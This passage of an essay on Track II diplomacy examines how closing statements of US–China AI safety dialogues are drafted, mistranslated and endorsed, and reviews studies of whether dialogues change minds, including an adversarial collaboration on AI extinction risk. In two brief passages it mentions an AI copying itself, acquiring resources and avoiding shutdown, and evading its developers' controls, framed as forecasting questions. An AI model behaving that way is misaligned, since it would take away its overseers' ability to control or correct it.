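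Saunders's September 9 version, *Draft Text Prepared by the Assistant Secretary of State*, survives with Vance's notes in the margin. One clause would have stopped new Israeli settlements "during these negotiations". Vance bracketed the phrase and underlined "these negotiations", perhaps because it was unclear which negotiations Saunders meant. The signed accords contain no such freeze, but removing the clause did not settle how long a freeze would last. Carter believed that Begin had separately promised one for as long as the talks on Palestinian self-rule lasted, while Begin insisted that he had promised only three months.

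In the textbook procedure, the third party listens first and writes afterwards. The Americans had started writing earlier. In August, the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Department of State* already called drafting texts urgent and assigned Saunders to plan how to present American proposals. Saunders describes a similar practice in a chapter of *International Negotiation*. During Henry Kissinger's shuttle between Israel and Syria in 1974, his team always brought its own draft of the final agreement but kept it off the table. Reporters were amazed to hear that after more than a week he supposedly had no text and was still discussing principles. Kissinger thought that if people began drafting before they had a common picture of the goal, arguments over words would hide the arguments over substance.

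### Why the first draft matters

The drafter has influence even when everyone can object to every line. Suppose American and Chinese experts are discussing how quickly a country should report a serious AI accident. The Americans would sign any deadline up to 72 hours rather than leave without an agreement, and the Chinese would sign any deadline of 24 hours or more. Both sides can veto the draft, but neither will veto a deadline it can accept, so the drafter can choose any deadline from 24 to 72 hours.

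Omissions are even harder to challenge. Critics respond to what is written, and someone who wants to add a missing subject, such as export controls, has to persuade the drafter to reopen the agenda. Participants also limit their complaints. A professor who dislikes twelve sentences may object to only the worst four, to avoid seeming obstructive on the last evening.

Camp David shows how much of a draft can make it into the final text. The signed accords, which the Center for Israel Education reprints, keep Saunders's opening about four wars and three great religions almost word for word. They also keep a transitional period of up to five years for the West Bank and Gaza, though that idea predates the draft. Historians can compare the texts because many annotated drafts survive, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* explains. The record of what people said about the drafts is weaker,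 because the American notes are summaries, and the Center for Israel Education finds them incomplete compared with the Israeli transcripts.

Simmons recommends the method for complex negotiations in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, partly on the basis of interviews with Fisher's colleagues who had used it. They are well placed to describe the method but were likely to approve of it. At Camp David, Carter could also back his draft with the influence of the United States, which no workshop facilitator can do. The closest equivalent in a meeting of experts is a deadline, such as an appointment to present the statement to officials the next morning.

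### Four documents compared

None of these four documents binds a government, and there seems to be no public first draft of any of them.

| Document | Who wrote it | Who could object | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| London declaration on AI safety, April 2026 | The participants, by the hosts' account | Anyone who was asked to sign | The people who signed |
| US–China agreement on the digital economy, October 2025 | Not stated | Apparently either delegation | Two delegations, listed by name but without signatures |
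| Chair's summary on AI and nuclear energy, Vienna, December 2025 | Unnamed authors | Not stated | The authors |
| Asilomar principles, April 2026 | A secretariat | Not stated, beyond the secretariat itself | The secretariat |

The London declaration came out of the fifth International Dialogue on AI Safety. Over three days, the scientists and governance experts "drafted and signed a consensus statement", according to Tsinghua University. Signatures are the clearest evidence of agreement in any of these documents because they show that named people could accept the whole text, though not who chose the subjects. The announcement includes the signatories but no separate list of attendees, so readers cannot tell whether anyone refused to sign.

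The English text has about 1,500 words and a dozen priorities. A large group could hardly write that from scratch between sessions, so somebody probably arrived with a draft. Earlier meetings left even less time. IDAIS says that in Beijing and Venice, the statement grew out of the first day's discussions and the scientists presented it to officials or policymakers on the second. Unless a draft had gone out beforehand, participants had one evening and one night to raise objections. No public account describes what changed overnight, or whether the Chinese version was ready before participants agreed to the English one.

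*U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2025) rests its authority on the words "Both sides agreed". The National Committee, an American nonprofit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held the meeting in Beijing, the eighth in a series. Leaders of both organizations were in the delegations, and the document mentions no third party.

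A reader can infer that neither delegation objected strongly enough to stop the text. The lists name eight Americans and about twice as many Chinese, but "both sides" doesn't show how many people on each supported a given sentence. Both sides "agreed" on some points, while participants "emphasized" others. The text also records a disagreement implicitly, by attributing the view that Beijing's controls on rare earth exports are a response to American chip controls to the Chinese participants alone.

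Nearly all the recommendations address both governments. One exception is a request that the United States make it easier for Chinese scholars to get visas for conferences. The Chinese side may have asked for this, but American researchers also want their Chinese colleagues to attend, so it is poor evidence of who drafted the recommendations.

Somebody also finished the agreement after the meeting ended on October 31. It refers to a TikTok deal reached afterwards and a charge on sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which President Trump announced in December. These additions look harmless, but the published text includes no statement on whether the delegates approved them, and a late editor could change a more sensitive passage in the same way.

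**The Vienna summary** comes from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which organized and moderated a one-day meeting of non-government experts with two research centers. GCSP's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026) typically introduces points with "It was noted", so readers can't tell whether one expert made a point or all of them did. It claims unanimity only once, for the view that the United States and China could cooperate on AI and nuclear energy, and anyone who doubted that would have had little reason to attend. Each session also ends with recommendations, such as a joint working group on civil nuclear cooperation, but the summary does not show how many experts supported them.

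A chair's summary that doesn't list participants has an advantage, though, because nobody has to sign it. This one criticizes both America's nuclear deal with India and China's export of a nuclear power plant to Pakistan for lowering non-proliferation standards. A Chinese expert at a state institute could hardly sign the criticism of China's export.

It is less clear who is responsible for the text. GCSP's web page, dated five weeks after the meeting, attributes the views to "the authors" rather than to the "four facilitating organizations", but it names no authors and only three organizations.

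*The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) came out of a California conference on AI and nuclear and biological weapons, which was not built around two rival sides. The text opens with "We, the Secretariat, adopt", and five people put their names to it. They based the principles on discussions among more than 100 experts but don't claim that those experts agreed, and they leave the principles open to refinement.

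The document claims only to be written "on the basis of deliberations among" the participants, which let the secretariat write bluntly. One principle describes AI companies as "geopolitical actors" whose legal and financial obligations should put preventing extinction first. Some of the industry participants might have disputed that sentence at length. The number 100 can still mislead, because a journalist in a hurry may report that 100 people endorsed the document.

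The organizers of AI dialogues could easily be more open about who drafts their closing documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists three lead writers, a steering committee, a secretariat and more than 100 contributors, who take part in their individual capacities. All four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety sit on the steering committee, so they have already worked with named drafters.

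The contributors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Huawei and Alibaba, a wider range of companies than the dialogues' statements have attracted. But contributing to a long report on research priorities commits a person to less than signing a statement does. The report also describes itself as "not a policy document", which presumably made it easier for some of them to take part.

### The English and the Chinese

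Tsinghua University published the London declaration in both languages and labels the Chinese an official translation of the English original. Anyone who wanted to change the wording therefore had to do it in English, which favors native speakers and people who have worked abroad. The two versions differ in several places:

| English original | Literal meaning of the Chinese |
|---|---|
| States should "commit to prevention efforts" | States should commit to *joint* efforts at prevention |
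| Leading AI countries should develop "domestic capacity" to test models | They should develop *zizhu* capacity, meaning independent or self-reliant |
| "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake | Hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives are at stake |

A government working alone could satisfy the first line in English but not in Chinese. The difference is small in context, because both versions go on to call for coordination, especially between the United States and China.

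The word *zizhu* matters more because Chinese leaders regularly use it when calling for technology that does not depend on foreigners. An American may read "domestic capacity" as a proposal for each country to have a competent testing laboratory. A Chinese official could read the translation as support for avoiding foreign tests, which would make it harder for the two countries to trust each other's results.

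The third difference is surely a mistake. The sum of money is about ten times smaller in the Chinese text than in the English, and the number of deaths is about ten times larger. Nobody could have a political reason for making both changes. English and Chinese group large numbers differently, which already causes trouble for interpreters. The error reached an official translation, so it seems nobody checked the two texts line by line.

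In the English version of the first statement, from 2023, which CHAI published, the signatories believed AI "may pose an existential risk"; in the Chinese version, they believed it *will*. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a risk is only a possibility, but it could mislead a reader comparing how worried the two countries' scientists are. The English also recommended that developers "should" satisfy regulators, while in the Chinese they *must* do so to obtain approval, which sounds much more like a licensing system.

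The English version of the 2023 statement called AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone and that markets therefore tend to underfund. The Chinese version said only "common interest", a diplomatic phrase that doesn't imply a need for public money. A year later, the Venice statement used the standard Chinese term for a public good. IDAIS also displays a different Chinese translation of the 2023 statement's first sentence, so two Chinese versions are in circulation.

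Treaties usually specify which language versions count as authentic. No court interprets a dialogue's closing statement, but the organizers could still say which version the participants approved. They could also ask one bilingual person from each side to compare the texts before anyone signs. This would take a few hours, so it would be better not to schedule the officials for the next morning.

### Choosing a form, or none

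A signed statement is the best choice when the aim is to show the public that particular people hold a view. It works poorly for a group that includes people who agree but cannot say so publicly. Conveners who want to hand proposals to two governments do better with a text agreed between delegations, provided it marks where they differed and nobody edits it afterwards without asking the delegations.

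A chair's summary suits a frank discussion because it can report objections and unpopular ideas that no delegation would publicly endorse. Readers have to trust the chair, so the chair should be a named person and let participants correct errors before publication. It also helps to state how far participants agreed. After a closed workshop in Singapore in December 2024, Concordia AI warned that its summary reflected "some common views" and that participants did not necessarily endorse all of it. A secretariat's principles are useful for starting a debate on a new subject, if the organizers say that the principles are their own.

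Sometimes it is better to publish nothing. The participants in Burton's London workshops needed room for ideas they might later reject, and people who know that a statement is due start defending its wording before the discussion is over. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published nothing for several years and could then publish specific points of agreement. Publishing nothing is also safer when a missing signature would expose someone at home, or when the only wording everyone accepts is that dialogue should continue.

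A group that publishes nothing can still give both governments the same private note on its ideas, so that neither has to rely on what participants remember. It should also decide what the hosts, funders and participants may say about the meeting. Otherwise a supporter's notice can become the main public account, as CUSEF's did for the US–China nuclear dialogue in Beijing.

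## Studies that measured whether minds changed

People's willingness to sign a closing statement doesn't show that the meeting changed their minds, because a scientist who signs a warning about AI may have fully agreed with it before arriving. To measure change, researchers need to ask participants the same questions before and after the meeting, and preferably also ask similar people who didn't attend. Organizations offer hundreds of dialogue programs every year, but Bruneau and Saxe (2012) point out that few scientists have studied whether they work.

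### Learning, unlearning and Oslo

For a workshop to affect a conflict, participants have to learn something, retain it when they go home and use it there. Rouhana divides the learning into three parts. Participants begin to see the other side as a range of parties and factions instead of a single hostile group. They understand its needs and political limits in more detail. They also come to see its members as human beings. This last change is poor evidence that a workshop worked, because many people who accept an invitation already saw the other side as human long before.

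Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose eight people from one side attend. If half of them learn something important, half of those can still apply it six months later, and half of those say so to anyone who matters, only one person is left.

Members of the continuing Israeli–Palestinian groups sometimes had to relearn things they had learned in earlier meetings. Rouhana calls this loss "unlearning". Between meetings, participants heard every attack and arrest explained only from their own side's point of view. This is a facilitator's impression, not a measurement, but it is more believable than most such impressions because it reflects badly on his own workshops.

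The third step is hard to measure because people change an idea's wording to make it acceptable. Before Northern Ireland's 1998 referendum on its peace agreement, a Unionist leader admitted to saying "responsibility sharing" because voters liked it better than "power sharing". A researcher who searched that leader's speeches for "power sharing" would have concluded that the idea had not spread.

Kelman made a much larger claim, that the workshops had contributed to the Oslo accords. He argued that they had prepared people to negotiate productively, supplied information and ideas that the negotiators used, and helped create a political atmosphere in which the two sides could accept a new relationship. Rouhana found no clear evidence for this claim. Historians could at least partly check the first two contributions by finding out which negotiators had attended and comparing their drafts with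 workshop papers, but the claim about atmosphere is much harder to test.

There were other causes. The Gulf War had weakened the PLO, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Israel was tired of confrontation with the Palestinians in the occupied territories. Rouhana thinks these strategic reasons mattered most, but that hundreds of unofficial meetings may have built support that the Israeli government could draw on once it decided to negotiate. That seems plausible, and it would mean that any single workshop contributed very little.

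### Three experiments with pairs

The best evidence for Kelman's method over its rivals comes from an experiment with students. Cross and Rosenthal (1999), in *Three Models of Conflict Resolution*, put Jewish and Arab students in mixed pairs to discuss the dispute over Jerusalem. Each pair used one of three methods:

- In distributive bargaining, the two sides divide something fixed, so whatever one gains the other loses.
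- In integrative bargaining, they look for trades that leave both better off, for example by exchanging control of one site for guaranteed access to another.
- In interactive problem solving, which is Kelman's approach, they start with the needs and fears behind each side's demands.

The researchers measured the students' pessimism about the conflict and their attitudes toward the other group. As predicted, students who used interactive problem solving ended up the least pessimistic, and their attitudes improved the most.

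Every student in this experiment met someone from the other side, so contact alone cannot explain the difference between the methods. This makes the experiment stronger than a study that only compares workshop participants with people who did not attend. However, the students had no ministry to answer to, and they met in pairs, which do not need a facilitator to keep several people from talking at once. Less pessimism is also an ambiguous result, because someone who has had a good conversation about Jerusalem may become more hopeful than the politics justify.

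Bruneau and Saxe ran two more experiments in which pairs communicated by video and text. One paired Israelis with Palestinians, and the other paired white Americans in Arizona with Mexican immigrants. In each pair, one person described the hardships of life in their own society, and the other put the description into their own words. Palestinians' and immigrants' attitudes improved more when they described their lives, while Israelis' and white Americans' attitudes improved more when they listened.

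In Kelman's workshops, both sides did both jobs for about equally long. If these results carry over, treating the sides equally may affect them differently, and a facilitator who has to shorten the schedule should be careful about which half to cut. The results also fit Rouhana and Korper's argument that the weaker and stronger sides want different things from a meeting. Which side would be weaker is less obvious in a workshop of American and Chinese AI scientists.

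### Do the effects last?

Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, followed up a four-day peace workshop in Sri Lanka, where the government was fighting Tamil separatists. They compared participants with two groups of people who had not attended. A year later, the participants still showed more empathy toward members of the other ethnic group. They also gave more money to help poor children from that group.

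The donations are valuable evidence because giving away money is harder than expressing sympathy on a survey. The one-year gap also matters because it left plenty of time for the unlearning Rouhana describes. But helping poor children is easier than accepting a political compromise with their parents, and the study does not show that participants had become more willing to accept one.

A later experiment in Sri Lanka, which Kate Lonergan conducted for USIP, was less encouraging. She randomly assigned people to a reconciliation program at the University of Colombo and concluded that it may have had only a limited effect on attitudes linked to the risk of mass atrocities. She attributed this partly to the program's short timeline and a risk of selection bias, and warned that it is hard to write survey questions that measure such attitudes accurately. The two studies do not contradict each other,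 because they tested different programs and asked about different attitudes, but together they make it hard to say that peace workshops work without specifying the workshop and its goal.

Political events can also outweigh a workshop's effects. Rouhana describes research by David Bargal and Haviva Bar, who compared Arab and Jewish high school students who had attended workshops with students who had not, each year from 1984 to 1988. In some years attitudes changed as the organizers wanted, and in others they changed in the opposite direction. Bargal and Bar suspected that major political events mattered more than the workshops. They also thought their questionnaires had missed some of the change, and recommended interviews and similar methods. They may be right about the questionnaires, but researchers with disappointing results have a reason to blame how they measured them.

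If Bargal and Bar had studied only one good year, they could have published a success.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The closest study to an AI dialogue took place in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, recruited 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would destroy humanity. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

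Eleven participants were worried about AI. Most were AI safety specialists or researchers who knew the field well. The other eleven were skeptics, including nine "superforecasters", who have outstanding records in predicting world events. All the skeptics had taken part in an earlier tournament by the institute, in which experts and superforecasters also failed to persuade each other. Critics of that tournament had suggested that the two groups had not argued enough or had not understood each other.

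Participants debated on an online forum, where moderators started discussions on the main disagreements and stepped in when people became combative. Every two weeks, each person also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two summarized each other's views, much as Kelman's participants did, and then looked for events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

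Before and after, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either that humanity died out or that civilization collapsed so completely that, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group, median | 25% | 20% |
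| Worried group, average | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Worried group, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, average | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried group's median fell. It isn't clear that the skeptics became more worried, since their median rose but their average fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another made a change only to correct a typing error.

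Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but the discussions may have persuaded only one or two of the six, or none. Three said they had become more optimistic because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to respond. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people would survive, and one gave no reason.

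### What the forecasters learned instead

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. In a final survey, each group summarized the other's best arguments in much the same terms as that group did. A few people still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them. Seven skeptics and six worried participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the other group.

The two camps differed more in what they counted as evidence. The skeptics thought the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when a more intelligent species arrived. A facilitator can bring such a difference into the open but probably couldn't remove it in eight weeks.

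The search for decisive evidence also had modest results. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer could be expected to reduce the disagreement between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

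This is partly because people's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to have later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent would contradict themselves by expecting more than a 10 percent chance of raising it to 1 percent, because a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent estimate already contributes 0.1 percent to the average. A very confident skeptic should therefore expect most meetings to leave their estimate unchanged.

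The skeptics also gave little weight to the other camp's opinions. When the organizers asked what would happen if alignment researchers became much less worried, the worried group said they would too, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered said it would make no difference to them. Both groups expected to learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. A statement signed only by scientists who already fear AI may therefore carry little weight with skeptical readers. A convener who wants to reach skeptics may do better to invite a few people they respect than to collect more famous signatures from the worried side.

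The participants found some unexpected agreement after one of them suggested asking about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The worried group saw a 40 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable within the next thousand years, and the skeptics saw a 30 percent chance. For the years before 2100 alone, the figures were 35 and 7.6 percent. The answers showed that the two camps disagreed largely about timing, but the question did not change anybody's mind.

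The study has serious gaps as a test of facilitation. A few calls had no moderator, but they do not provide a comparison because everyone also used the moderated forum. The project also treated the two camps differently. It gave the skeptics reading on AI risk and offered them question sessions with experts on it, but the published description mentions no equivalent program for the worried group. Open Philanthropy, the Safe AI Forum's largest known donor, paid for the study, and its staff recommended both the reading and some of the worried participants. If the organizers hoped to make the skeptics worry more, they failed. This suggests that a convener's opinions do not easily influence confident, well-informed participants, but it does not show that those participants thought the process was fair.

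*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, asks whether a longer project with meetings in person would have done better. It might have, because people who eat together for three days may admit doubts that they would not type on a forum. The participants did not represent rival states, so the study cannot show whether facilitation would help an American and a Chinese scientist trust each other's intentions.

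### Later surveys

The estimates from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because AI has advanced much faster than either camp expected. In the earlier 2022 tournament, superforecasters predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts predicted 2030. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. You On AI's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a September 2025 follow-up that found both groups had badly underestimated short-term progress. Superforecasters had given only a 9.7 percent probability to AI benchmark results that occurred.

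This weakens the skeptics' claim to be better forecasters, at least about AI's abilities. It does not show who was right about extinction, because someone can underestimate how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that people will control it. But the skeptics had said demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The survey cannot show whether they were unconcerned because they lacked information or had not read about the danger because they thought it was imaginary. The 2023 skeptics spent weeks learning the arguments and hardly changed their views, which favors the second explanation for people like them. An expert who has never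 heard the arguments might react differently. A facilitator can reasonably offer a technical briefing so that everyone understands the terms, but shouldn't count on it to produce agreement.

### Interviews and comparisons of many dialogues

Senior officials rarely agree to join experiments, so most research on Track II diplomacy relies on interviews and case studies. Dalia Dassa Kaye's *Talking to the Enemy* (2007), a study for the RAND Corporation, compares regional security dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia. Kaye examines whether the people who attended changed, whether foreign ideas were adapted to local politics, and whether those ideas entered government policy. The evidence was stronger for changes in a small circle of participants than for changes in policy.

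In *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (2012), Esra Çuhadar and Bruce Dayton distinguish Israeli–Palestinian initiatives that aim to improve relationships from those that aim to produce proposals. An evaluator needs to know which kind a dialogue is before deciding what to measure. For example, a group drafting rules for reporting AI accidents may produce good rules even if its members dislike each other as much at the end as at the beginning.

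Unlike experiments with students, comparisons like these cover the kind of people who attend real dialogues. Researchers can also use them to trace an idea over years. But interviewers depend on what people remember and are willing to disclose, and participants in a dialogue that collapsed after one bad meeting are less likely to want to discuss it. For the AI dialogues, the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary and the IDAIS statements show what participants produced together, but not what each person believed beforehand.

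### Why the facilitator's effect is hard to isolate

Selection can make a meeting look persuasive even if it changed nobody's mind. In a survey by the research group AI Impacts, roughly 40 percent of respondents saw more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes from AI. If 95 percent of the participants in a dialogue hold that view on the last day, the discussion may have been very persuasive, or the organizers may have invited people who already held it.

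Asking people before and after the meetings helps with that problem but doesn't separate the effect of the meetings from that of outside events. Suppose 20 experts lower their average estimate of some risk from 30 to 24 percent during a month of meetings. If 20 similar experts who didn't attend go from 30 to 25 percent in the same month, the meetings probably explain about one point of the change and the news explains the other five. The Forecasting Research Institute had no comparison group, so it had to rely on participants' own explanations.

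Even a good comparison with people who did not attend measures the effect of the whole event, including the reading, the dinners and the other guests. To isolate the facilitator's effect, researchers need a similar meeting without one. The China–Europe and US–China talks differed in too many other ways to provide this comparison.

Participants are not very reliable judges either. People who have flown to Beijing for three days want to believe the trip was worthwhile. Others find it hard to say whether their minds changed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scientists said when researchers asked whether working with an opponent had changed either side's beliefs. About 34 percent reported a change, 24 percent reported none, and 41 percent gave more complicated answers. One scientist's answer, "Each theory has evolved a bit," could count as a yes or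 a no.

Finally, organizers often evaluate their own workshops. Their reputations and funding may depend on the result, but Rouhana thinks even honest organizers overestimate their influence because they see the conflict mainly through the workshop, while participants spend only a few days there and live with the conflict the rest of the time. An organizer who has watched eight people learn to trust each other may report that the workshop built trust between two nations.

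Rouhana also explains why better experiments are rare. Organizers would have to turn away some suitable people at random, participants may resent being research subjects, and questionnaires can disturb the discussion or threaten confidentiality. He suggests testing methods on students first. Different groups could spend two 90-minute sessions on political needs, sensitivity training, forgiveness or negotiation skills, and researchers could compare what each group learned.

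### A test that AI dialogues could run

Conveners of AI dialogues could do something similar with real experts. They could invite more people than there are places, fill some seats by choice and the rest by lottery, and promise the losers a place at the next meeting. Researchers would compare only the lottery's winners and losers, who would all answer the same short questionnaire in private before the meeting, just after it and six months later.

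At the meeting, participants could spend half a day in small mixed groups, again assigned by lottery. An outside facilitator would run half of the groups, and participants, one from each country, would jointly chair the others. All the groups would have the same topic, papers, interpreters and amount of time, so the comparison would separate the facilitator's effect from the effect of the meeting itself.

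The questionnaire should cover more than the chance of extinction. It could ask how likely a leading AI system is to evade its developers' controls within two years, and whether a particular inspection rule would work. Each person would also guess the other delegation's median answer. Suppose the Americans first guess that the Chinese median is 10 percent, when it is really 30. If they guess 27 percent after the meeting, they understand their counterparts much better, even if no American has changed their own estimate. Measuring this is a fairer test of a facilitator, whose job is to help people understand each other rather than push them toward one opinion.

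After six months, researchers could ask for the same guesses again to measure unlearning. They could also ask whether participants had briefed an official, changed a research plan or contacted someone from the other side. Answers about these actions depend on memory, but participants could support some of them with a published paper or a new joint project.

One meeting would be much too small to measure a facilitator's effect. Suppose that people's estimates typically drift by about 10 percentage points between surveys for unrelated reasons. With 12 people in facilitated groups and 12 in unfacilitated ones, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the facilitator's effect only if it were about 11 points or more. With 100 people in each condition, they would have the same chance of detecting a 4-point effect. Because people in the same group influence each other, a real study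 would need more participants than this. Several conveners would therefore have to use the same questions and combine their results over a few years.

Participants' answers also have to stay private. A Chinese scientist may be willing to estimate a technical risk but not to write down whether Beijing would keep a promise, so the questionnaire should leave out questions about participants' own governments. Participants could answer under code numbers, in their own language, and skip any question. A researcher who does not work for the convener could hold the answers and publish only combined figures from several meetings.

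The conveners should agree, before seeing those figures, to publish them. If the groups chaired by two participants do just as well, a dialogue with a small budget could pay for better interpreters instead of an outside facilitator.
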